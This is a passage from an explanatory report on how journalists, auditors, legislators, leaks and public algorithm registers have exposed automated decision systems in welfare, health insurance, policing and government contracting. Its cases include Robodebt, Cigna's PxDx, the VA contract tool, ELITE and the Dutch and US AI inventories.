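Compelling people to give evidence can also make it harder to prosecute them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and in March 2026 it found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell. Withnell had misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had later become prime minister, and Catherine Halbert, an official whom the Royal Commission had found to have knowingly misled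 the Ombudsman. The two bodies applied different tests, since misleading conduct does not always meet the legal definition of corruption.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions and let independent experts examine the rules. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and publication of important tribunal decisions on social security. Publishing those tribunal decisions could have exposed Robodebt much sooner, at little cost. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still asking for a law on automated decisions, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

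### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often made them repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes in their paperwork. These wrongful demands became a scandal well before the public learned much about the software involved.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents who had used the same childminding agency and had all lost their benefits. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in August 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then questioned ministers persistently, while journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated. The journalists could find a story in a client's file, the members could base a precise question on that story, and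 the lawyer could check the minister's answer against the file.

None of them needed to know about an algorithm to show that the demands were unjust. In the cases that started the affair, a team of officials had treated all the agency's customers as suspects. Separately, the tax authority had been using a risk-scoring model since about 2013 to choose benefit applications for staff to check. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's risk indicators was whether applicants had Dutch nationality, and judged this discriminatory.

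That was almost three years after the ombudsman's report. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. A parent who had followed all this still could not tell whether the model had flagged their application. The harsh repayment rules and the officials' suspicion of whole groups could have ruined a family that the model never flagged.

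### Insurers' internal documents

Legislators can also investigate private companies, which FOI laws generally don't cover. On 17 May 2023, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began examining UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest providers of Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans replace the government's own Medicare insurance and often require a doctor to get approval before treatment. The senators wanted to know how often the companies refused approval and whether software was involved in those decisions.

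*Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, focuses on post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this care rose sharply while its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

| UnitedHealthcare requests | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
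|---|---|---|
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

Only the overall rate was public, and it did not reveal the change because post-acute care is a small part of all requests. If post-acute care made up 2% of requests, for example, a rise of 14 percentage points in its rate would add less than 0.3 points to the overall rate. Even the regulator did not collect figures for each type of care, so neither patients nor officials could have found the increase in published data.

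The internal documents also showed that in early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff should review. Committee minutes recorded that the test had led to faster handling and more refusals, and attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month. In December 2022, a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

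CVS tested a model designed to approve as many hospital admissions as possible and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests the company wanted to refuse. In April 2021, CVS began using AI to cut its spending on nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

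These findings are good evidence that both companies judged automation partly by how much it saved, but they do not show that software caused the rise in refusals. UnitedHealthcare made other changes at the same time, including handing the management of post-acute care to naviHealth, the sister company behind the nH Predict software. The insurers told the subcommittee that their software could only approve requests and that doctors made any final refusal on medical grounds. The staff found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to refuse care, and they described the figures as troubling whether people or software had made the decisions.

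Unlike the patients suing UnitedHealth, the subcommittee could compare three companies, and it published its results after 17 months.

In July 2026, two of its members asked the same insurers for more records after new reports by a government inspector general, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

### Searches that agencies did not know about

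An audit can reveal that an organisation does not know which systems its own staff use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers about facial recognition. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) reports that 14 of them used it in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems belonging to outsiders, such as state governments or companies. Only one knew which outside systems its employees were using, and FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* identifies it as Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

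Officials at another agency first told the auditors that their staff did not use outside systems. When the auditors asked how they knew, the agency polled its employees and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on such a system, as GAO's Gretta Goodwin explained in Marketplace's *Not even the government knows the full extent* (2021). An FOI request to this agency might have produced the same mistaken denial, and the requester would have had little reason to doubt it.

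A poll of employees is still weak evidence, because they may forget a search or prefer not to mention it. At one agency, officials had to work from memory. The companies and states that owned the systems may have logged each search, and those logs would be more reliable. GAO also left some details out of the public version of its audit because agencies considered them sensitive.

Auditors can recommend changes but usually cannot order them. GAO asked 13 agencies to track the outside systems their staff used and to assess the risks. The FBI adopted a tracking policy in August 2022, and the Fish and Wildlife Service gave up its subscription to the one system it had used. In March 2026, almost five years after the audit, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had no tracking in place. Both were waiting for a Justice Department policy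 that was on hold.

To find informal use of chatbots, an auditor would also have to question staff, or examine network records.

### Ashley Deeks's double black box

Discovery is hardest where the law keeps a system secret. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her 2025 book, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that AI in national security is hidden in two ways. Classification stops outsiders from seeing what the government does, and the complexity of AI stops even its users from understanding why a system recommends something. Journalists, ordinary litigants and people making FOI requests can rarely get past classification. The public therefore depends on people with authorised access: members of congressional committees, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers.

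Deeks argues that AI makes the work of each harder. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from the book, gives the example of a government lawyer deciding whether an operation is legal. The lawyer can ask a human analyst for reasons, but may be unable to learn which factors an algorithm weighed, or whether a contractor trained it on data that the government had collected unlawfully. Engineers gain influence over decisions that lawyers and policymakers used to make. Members of Congress, who already struggle to understand complex surveillance programmes, may not know which incidents involved AI and so may not investigate them.

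Even honest officials can mislead an overseer if they don't understand a system. Deeks points out that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood some non-AI surveillance tools and gave the court supervising them a wrong account of how the tools worked.

Deeks proposes several remedies:

- Congress should pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert operations, which requires reports to selected members.
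- If Congress can't agree on that, it should at least require the government to report its uses of such AI.
- A joint committee on AI, with permanent staff, would give legislators their own experts.
- Several government departments should review each high-risk tool together.
- Agencies should publicly explain why and how they intend to use AI, even if particular operations stay secret.

The first three would make the secret shallower in Pozen's sense, though they would not tell the public about a system. Deeks also hopes for pressure from foreign allies, state governments and technology companies, which the government needs for some of its work.

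Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, welcomes reports to Congress but doubts that existing reporting models suit AI. Officials can report a covert operation as a single event, but an AI system that supports commanders may run all day and influence thousands of choices, so Congress would have to decide which ones must be reported. Legislators might also lack the expertise to judge the reports. Deeks herself acknowledges that many in both parties see AI as essential to competing with China and may not want to examine its use closely.

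Patel is more doubtful about technology companies, which sell these systems and often oppose regulation. She also expects agencies' public explanations to be vague. She instead proposes extending disclosures that have already worked. Congress has made the government review important rulings of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some programmes operate. Congress could require the same for rulings about AI, and for summaries of the classified inventories that agencies had to compile under an October 2024 presidential memorandum.

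Patel's proposal is more practical for someone outside the government, because even a redacted ruling reveals that a programme exists. It would still depend on agencies telling the court about their AI. AI's complexity matters less at that stage than Deeks's image suggests. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to do on a calculator, but officials kept it out of a Cabinet proposal.

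## Journalism and leaks

In a leak, someone with authorised access passes on internal information without permission. This doesn't require a new government, a committee majority or a court order. For example, any official who knew that Robodebt would average people's incomes could have told a reporter in early 2015, more than a year before the scheme was in full operation.

### Why a leak can expose a deep secret

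Most legal routes help outsiders only if they already know something about a system. An insider knows that the system exists and may also have its manual, code or results, so a reporter who talks to one can learn of a deep secret and get evidence of it on the same day.

People who use official routes can spend years seeking information about a system they already know exists, as the reporters in Rotterdam did. Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab studied fraud detection at Denmark's welfare agency from May 2022 to April 2024. The agency supplied redacted documents but refused full access to its code and data, partly because fraudsters might exploit them. When Amnesty asked how the models treated different groups, the agency replied that it had no history to share because it overwrote its records of high-risk cases. An employee could have seen those ratings before the agency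 overwrote them.

But a leak happens only if an insider decides to speak, and that may take many years or never happen.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, revealed how the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to refuse some claims in bulk. Cigna had used the system for more than a decade.

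Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would pay for them. Software checked each relevant claim against the list. If the diagnosis did not match, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

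Dopke had signed a letter to Nick van Terheyden, a patient in Maryland, refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden, a doctor himself, suspected from the vague wording that she had taken little care with his case. He did not know about PxDx, and he could not have learned from the letter alone that his refusal was one of tens of thousands. He eventually won his appeal after an outside reviewer found the test justified.

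The documents also showed why Cigna wanted the system. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was often cheaper, but PxDx made refusals cheap. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and went ahead. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

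#### Cigna's reply

Cigna responded that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically approved 94% of the claims it checked, and that doctors could resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. The review took place after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from getting care. Cigna also said that most patients paid nothing extra after a refusal, because doctors in its network should not bill them.

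Cigna's 94% figure is compatible with the leaked numbers. If PxDx rejected 6% of claims, 300,000 refusals in two months would mean it had checked about 5 million. The reporters had acknowledged that they did not know how many claims the system approved, so Cigna's reply was useful, but it did not explain how a doctor could review a refusal in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna denied that PxDx involved algorithms or AI, and repeated in a court filing that it was not an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). PxDx may well contain no machine learning, but a fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. If a patient had asked whether AI had refused their claim, Cigna could have truthfully answered "no" without telling them about PxDx.

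#### What the leak could not prove

By May 2023, a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents, including any legal analysis of PxDx. ProPublica also reported that two organisations that accredit health insurers had opened investigations. State regulators began searching old complaints for signs of automatic refusals, which they had not known to look for.

Patients sued Cigna in July. One of them, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, but said he learned about the practice only from ProPublica's article. By then more than five years had passed since the refusal, and Cigna argued that he was too late to sue.

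Although the leak had proved that PxDx existed, three other patients could not show that Cigna had used it on them. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produced a separate letter and that no such letters existed for their claims. The patients had no evidence to the contrary. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, therefore dismissed their claims about the use of PxDx.

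Drozd let other patients continue suing. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Drozd's view that Cigna could not keep this promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the trial was due to start in November 2027. The public learned the main facts from the leak more than four years before any trial.

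### How reporters check leaked code

Leaked material can be forged, out of date or incomplete, and leaked code may be genuine but never have been used. Reporters therefore look for confirmation that does not depend on the source. When an agency hands over records itself, as the agency that runs Medicare did in the lawsuit Cohen and Guariglia described, nobody has to prove they are authentic.

In 2025, ProPublica investigated an AI tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used to review contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, had written the first version on 18 March, his second day in the job. The tool labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" to mark them as ones the VA could cancel. It assessed contracts rather than people, but the contracts supported veterans' hospitals and medical research.

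GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how the reporters worked:

1. A source gave reporter Vernal Coleman internal documents, including a memo on automating the choice of contracts. The source later supplied more files, with the code and some early results stored on a memory card.
2. Brandon Roberts, a reporter who works with software, compared the instructions in the code with the results.
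3. The team looked up the flagged contracts on public websites to see whether the department had cancelled them, and tried to speak to people who knew what the contracts were for.
4. They interviewed Lavingia, first off the record and then publicly after he had left DOGE.

They also showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing. Lavingia's account was especially valuable because he could confirm who had written the code and how he had used it, while the experts could only judge its quality.

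#### What the veterans' contracts tool did

The tool used a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, first to extract details such as a contract's value and then to judge whether the department could do without the contract. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words.

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The tool had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases.

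The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but gave the model little information about how a hospital works. ProPublica published parts of them with experts' comments. The model failed to extract any details of one contract, for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, but still labelled it "munchable". The reporters also noticed that the only corrections to the instructions dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

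The leak did not show how many contracts the VA cancelled because of the tool. The department had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on DOGE's list. Lavingia said that people reviewed every cancellation, and the department described several rounds of review. Many employees told the reporters that they could not see who made the final decisions. ProPublica reported that two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

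The tool was partly public before the leak, because Lavingia had put a version of the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, in late March. The leak added the results, which exposed the false values and the mislabelled contracts.

ProPublica published its findings less than three months after Lavingia wrote the tool. In the similar case of the humanities grants, the details of how DOGE had used ChatGPT became public only after a lawsuit and eleven months.

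### ELITE and what reporters hold back

On 15 January 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported on ELITE, a tool that the data company Palantir was developing for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The article, *‘ELITE’*, describes a map of people whom ICE might deport, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. According to leaked material, some of the addresses came from the federal health department.

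404 Media compared the internal material with procurement records and an ICE officer's sworn testimony in an Oregon case about arrests without warrants, after buying the transcript. *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes the officer calling the tool "basically a map of the United States". He said officers would choose a densely marked area over a single house where the person they were looking for had perhaps a 10% chance of living.

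This supported the main claims about the map and the address scores. In February, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai cited the testimony when he ordered limits on such arrests in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that, according to his opinion, the map could include people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens, and an officer had said that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", inaccurate.

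The testimony did not show that ELITE had picked out the lead plaintiff. Officers went to an apartment complex after receiving "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office, checked number plates, and followed a van without confirming who was driving. ELITE may have helped them choose the area, but it would be hard to trace one arrest to a point on the map.

Official descriptions were less revealing. FedScoop reported that the homeland security department's list of AI systems, which appeared later in January, mainly presents ELITE as a way to extract information from documents such as warrants. When asked at a Senate hearing on 12 February whether the department kept a database of any kind, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, said "we don't have a database". He may have meant that ICE searches records held elsewhere. The leak enabled members of Congress to question his answer, and a letter from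 the Office of Representative Goldman (2026) cited 404 Media's report alongside Lyons's statement.

In *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, 404 Media later published what it called "a version" of the leaked user guide, with an image it had reconstructed. Reporters often retype or redraw leaked pages because small differences between copies, hidden file data or a visible username can identify the source. They may also remove details that would help someone evade a legitimate investigation, as well as the names of people in the files. Readers then can't inspect the original, so they have to trust the reporter's checks.

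### Greyball

Insiders are especially important when a company has designed its software to avoid detection. On 3 March 2017, the New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to enforce local rules, and to help drivers avoid them. The story's text in the AI Incident Database dates the wider programme to at least 2014 and lists cities such as Boston, Paris and Las Vegas. Vanian (2017) noted in *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program* that Uber had often fought regulators in those places.

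An official who tested Uber's app might have concluded that no cars were available. Outside tests work only if the system treats the tester like any other user, as Instacart treated the shoppers in the price study. Four current and former Uber employees exposed Greyball by describing it to the newspaper and supplying documents.

Uber's lawyers had approved Greyball, and a former Cigna executive said that Cigna's lawyers had approved PxDx. Legal approval makes speaking out riskier, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking.

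### Who is protected when they speak

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing they learned about through their work. The law may protect them from dismissal or other punishment, depending on what they report and to whom.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Does it cover telling a reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive (2019) | Workers, contractors and job applicants, in companies and public bodies | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including data protection | Usually only after official channels have failed, or in cases such as imminent danger to the public |
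| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of a law or regulation | No; it covers reports to public bodies and to certain people at the employer |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Staff who manage the most serious safety risks at developers of frontier AI models | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | No; it covers reports to authorities and to certain people at the company |
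| US Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most federal civil servants | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and serious dangers to the public | Yes, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified |

None of these laws gives general protection to someone who reveals a lawful system merely because the public does not know about it. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds for their belief about the law, but they do not always have to be right.

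Keeping an automated system secret can itself be unlawful. In the EU, an employer that rejects applicants by a solely automated process without telling them may be breaking the GDPR, so an employee could report it under the Whistleblower Directive. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them. An employee would have a much weaker case if a person makes the final decision and no other duty to disclose applies. The EU's AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act, which should help once the act's duties to inform people apply.

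A Cigna doctor who believed that PxDx broke California's rules on reviewing claims could have reported it to the state regulator with some protection under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. That section would not have clearly covered a doctor who went to ProPublica instead. Two former Cigna doctors asked ProPublica not to name them because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements.

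Federal employees have more freedom to speak to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to reduce security on some flights. An agency regulation prohibited the disclosure, but the court held that only a statute prohibiting it, or a presidential order to keep the information secret, would have removed his protection. To claim this protection, an employee might argue that an undisclosed scoring system with obvious errors amounts to gross mismanagement, but disagreeing with a lawful policy isn't enough.

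The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect workers who tell regulators, Congress or their employer about AI-related lawbreaking or serious dangers. Whistleblower Network News was still running a petition for it in 2026. The bill would not clearly cover an insurance employee who revealed a lawful but unannounced scoring model.

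Insiders who speak openly about their work can also lose their jobs. Lavingia said that DOGE dismissed him after he gave an interview about his work to the magazine *Fast Company*. He had defended the project rather than reported wrongdoing, so whistleblower law would probably not have helped him.

### The case against leaks

A leak can harm the people it is supposed to help. A file of fraud scores might contain names, illnesses and family details, and a claimant wrongly flagged by a model would not want a newspaper to repeat the accusation. Rotterdam's accidental release of its training data shows how easily personal details can be included with technical files. A careful reporter can leave these details out, but they become public if an insider puts everything online.

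Leaked rules can also help people game a system. After Lavingia published his code, some contractors wrote to ask how they could keep their contracts, though he welcomed the questions. Publishing details of an active police operation could put people in danger.

A leak also lets one employee override a decision to keep a system secret that others may have made lawfully and for good reasons. Insiders can misunderstand a system or hold a grudge, and unlike a minister or judge, they may never have to explain their choice in public. Reporting first to a regulator or inspector general reduces these risks, but it may achieve little if that office lacks the power to act, or if the people responsible for the system also control the response.

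Leaked evidence is usually partial as well, because the source chooses what to copy and may not have access to everything. ProPublica's VA files included results from early runs of the code, and Lavingia said that staff later corrected errors in the contract values. The reporters could show that the tool made serious mistakes, but not how many remained when the department made its decisions.

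## Algorithm registers and official inventories

An algorithm register is a public list of automated systems whose disclosure is required, so people don't have to rely on an insider who is willing to break the rules and leak the information. Anyone can read the register, even if they don't suspect that a system is making decisions about them. However, fewer than one in five of the countries that Adams and colleagues assessed require governments to disclose their systems.

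### How a register works

Whoever sets up a register has to decide which organisations must file, which of their systems they must list and what each record must contain. They also have to decide who checks the records and what happens to an organisation that files nothing.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies fill in to explain what a tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the completed records online. Central government departments must complete a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The government encourages other public bodies to do the same but does not require it, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

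The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has an entry for a decision tree that the health inspectorate uses. New healthcare providers fill in a form, and the decision tree helps the inspectorate choose which of them to look at first. The entry lists the algorithm as "impactful" and "in use", and records that the inspectorate carried out a data protection impact assessment. A provider that the inspectorate contacts could use the entry to ask what part the decision tree played.

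The organisation that files a record is often the only one that checks it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that American agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. Inventories can also mistakenly include systems that are not AI. In 2024, GAO, the federal audit office, checked the two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inventory and found that one was not AI.

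Penalties for filing nothing are weak or absent. The British guidance calls the standard mandatory but names no consequence for a body that ignores it, a gap Hale criticizes in *The Compliance Cut*. In the United States, the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirements had been developing since 2020. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials could not work out why earlier inventories had never appeared, because the responsible staff had changed and left little documentation.

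### Voluntary, compulsory and campaign-run registers

British public bodies published very few records of their algorithmic tools while doing so was voluntary. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) appeared in November 2021, but by February 2023 public bodies had used it to explain only six systems in current use, according to the Public Law Project (2023). The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. According to the government blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025), 59 records had been published by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months. Departments were probably using more tools by then, but that can hardly explain such a sudden increase.

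The Dutch register has grown much larger even though organisations have no legal duty to register their algorithms. It had 109 entries in December 2022 and 291 in February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 entries and 513 participating organisations as of 5 June 2026. Members of parliament had pressed ministers in a series of motions, and ministries had promised to register their most important systems by fixed dates.

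Parliament also asked whether the law should require registration. The responsible minister, E. van Marum, rejected this for the time being in a September 2025 letter (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Van Marum expected audits and other planned rules to make organisations register more of their systems, and asked the government's internal auditors to test how complete and accurate the entries were.

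Campaigners can keep a register without cooperation from officials. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched one in February 2023 with 41 government tools and had found 55 by October. Users can search by public authority to see how a tool works, which factors it relies on and whether it might affect some groups more than others. The register also flags tools that have had no impact assessment. Campaigners can include systems that a department would prefer not to disclose, but they have to find them first, and their information may be out of date.

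### Current rules and numbers

The main official registers cover such different things that their sizes say little about which government is most open.

| Register | Who files | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | Central departments and some related bodies; voluntary for others | Tools that influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public | 125 records in April 2026 |
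| Dutch register | Public bodies, with no legal duty | Algorithms, with priority for high-risk and "impactful" ones | 1,450 entries in June 2026 |
| US federal inventory | Most civilian federal agencies, by law | AI uses, including planned and retired ones | 3,611 uses, published in April 2026 |
| Canada's federal register | Federal institutions | AI systems | More than 400 at its launch in November 2025 |
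| China's algorithm filings | Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people | Algorithms that recommend, rank, generate content or assign work | Published in batches |
| EU database | Developers of high-risk AI, and public bodies that use it | Systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and benefits | Duty due in August 2026 under the original act; the Commission proposed a delay |

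The British figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, which also describes the government's promise to publish a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The government kept that promise by the end of the year. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, or tools that departments had failed to identify. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a separate and undated count, found 136 records from 73 bodies. Six were from the Department for Work and Pensions, which refused many freedom of information requests about fraud models.

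Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or were piloting, about half the total in the American inventory. Published growth rates differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70%, which implies about 2,100 uses the year before.

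Neither rate measures how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mostly because the agency began including research projects it had previously left out. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much.

Canada's register supplements an older directive, which requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment when they automate administrative decisions. In China, companies have had to give details of certain algorithms to the internet regulator since March 2022, and the regulator publishes a short version. A food delivery rider might learn from these filings that a dispatch algorithm exists. The filings don't cover government systems, so someone refused a state benefit would not find a government scoring system there.

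Developers must register high-risk products in the EU database, and public bodies must register their use of them, but private employers do not have to. Even when the database is complete, a job applicant could therefore find a CV-sorting product in it without learning which companies have bought it.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would delay these duties and remove a safeguard. Under the original act, a developer whose product falls in a high-risk area can decide that it poses no significant risk, but must still register it. The proposal would end this requirement, so outsiders might never learn that the developer had made that decision.

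### Police, migration and security

Governments exempt many of the systems that can harm people most. British departments may withhold information that could endanger health and safety, hinder law enforcement, damage someone's commercial interests or help people game a process. These are close to the grounds for refusing a freedom of information request, so a determined requester might be able to get most of what a register contains, but the register also makes it available to people who would never have asked.

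The American inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which GAO notes is exempt from certain public reporting requirements. The Justice Department listed 315 entries for 2025 but said it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. DHS listed 198 uses in 2024, but New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* points out that this total excludes classified tools.

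The United States publishes more about the automated systems it uses in immigration enforcement than the EU plans to. The DHS inventory includes facial recognition, number plate readers and a score for how likely someone is to abscond. Under the AI Act, systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section of the EU database that regulators can check but the public, including asylum seekers' lawyers, cannot.

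The American entries suggest that a government can usually disclose a system's name and general purpose without revealing sensitive details, such as how a border system detects forged passports. In 2025, the Dutch justice and asylum ministries and their agencies, including the police, had 32 systems in the public register, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

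### When officials decide that a system does not count

An agency can also follow a register's rules and disclose little if the rules let it decide how important its own systems are. American agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor its effects and give people a way to appeal. A use is high-impact if AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies classified 12% of their 2025 AI uses as high-impact.

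They listed another 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not", often because AI was not the principal basis for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to judge whether AI is the principal basis, since most such systems inform a person who then decides. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

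Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS avoids the high-risk label by pointing out that a person reviews the AI's output, and calls this reasoning a fallacy. The objection is strongest where the reviewer sees only what the software has selected. In the earlier example, the department could say it refused Daniel's claim because a document was missing, even though it asked him for that document only because of a score of 81.

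The 110 uses at least still appear in the American inventory, whereas California's list is empty. A 2023 state law told the Department of Technology to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and reported in 2025 that none of them used one. But the law covers systems that assist human decisions as well as those that replace them, and the state's prisons were using software that scores how likely people are to reoffend. Officials most likely made a similar judgement that the definition did not apply to their own software. Because the report had no entries, nobody could have discovered the disagreement by reading it.

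### Tests of completeness

To check whether a register is complete, someone needs another source of information about which systems exist. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and reported in October 2024 that they had named 433 systems. Only about 5% of these were in the public register. The true share may have been lower, since the auditors relied on what organisations told them and some systems may have been left out. Some of the 433 were experiments that may not have affected anyone yet.

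Two months later, the campaign group Open State Foundation estimated in *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024) that the register contained an even smaller share, 2% of all impactful government algorithms. The register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, which implies a total of up to about 34,000 algorithms. This total includes local government and systems other than AI, but it is much less certain than the auditors' count.

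Some Dutch organisations have since published their own totals, so readers can measure progress. In 2025, the customs service had identified 48 impactful algorithms and registered all of them. The tax authority had identified 84 and published 35 entries, some covering several algorithms, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. The benefits agency, which was part of the tax authority during the childcare benefits affair, was due to finish in 2026.

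On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) relayed a *de Volkskrant* report that the benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm. Since 2022 the agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help in time. More than 1,800 parents had accepted this help by June 2024. But the Court of Audit had warned in May 2025 that staff who investigate abuse could read the notes of parents' conversations with their helpers. A parent deciding whether to accept help would have good reason to want to know about the algorithm, but could not find it in the national register.

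US reviews have found similar gaps. DHS at first omitted 66 AI uses from its reporting, including a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), its inspector general found, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). After reviewing the inventories of 23 agencies, GAO told 15 of them to correct or complete theirs.

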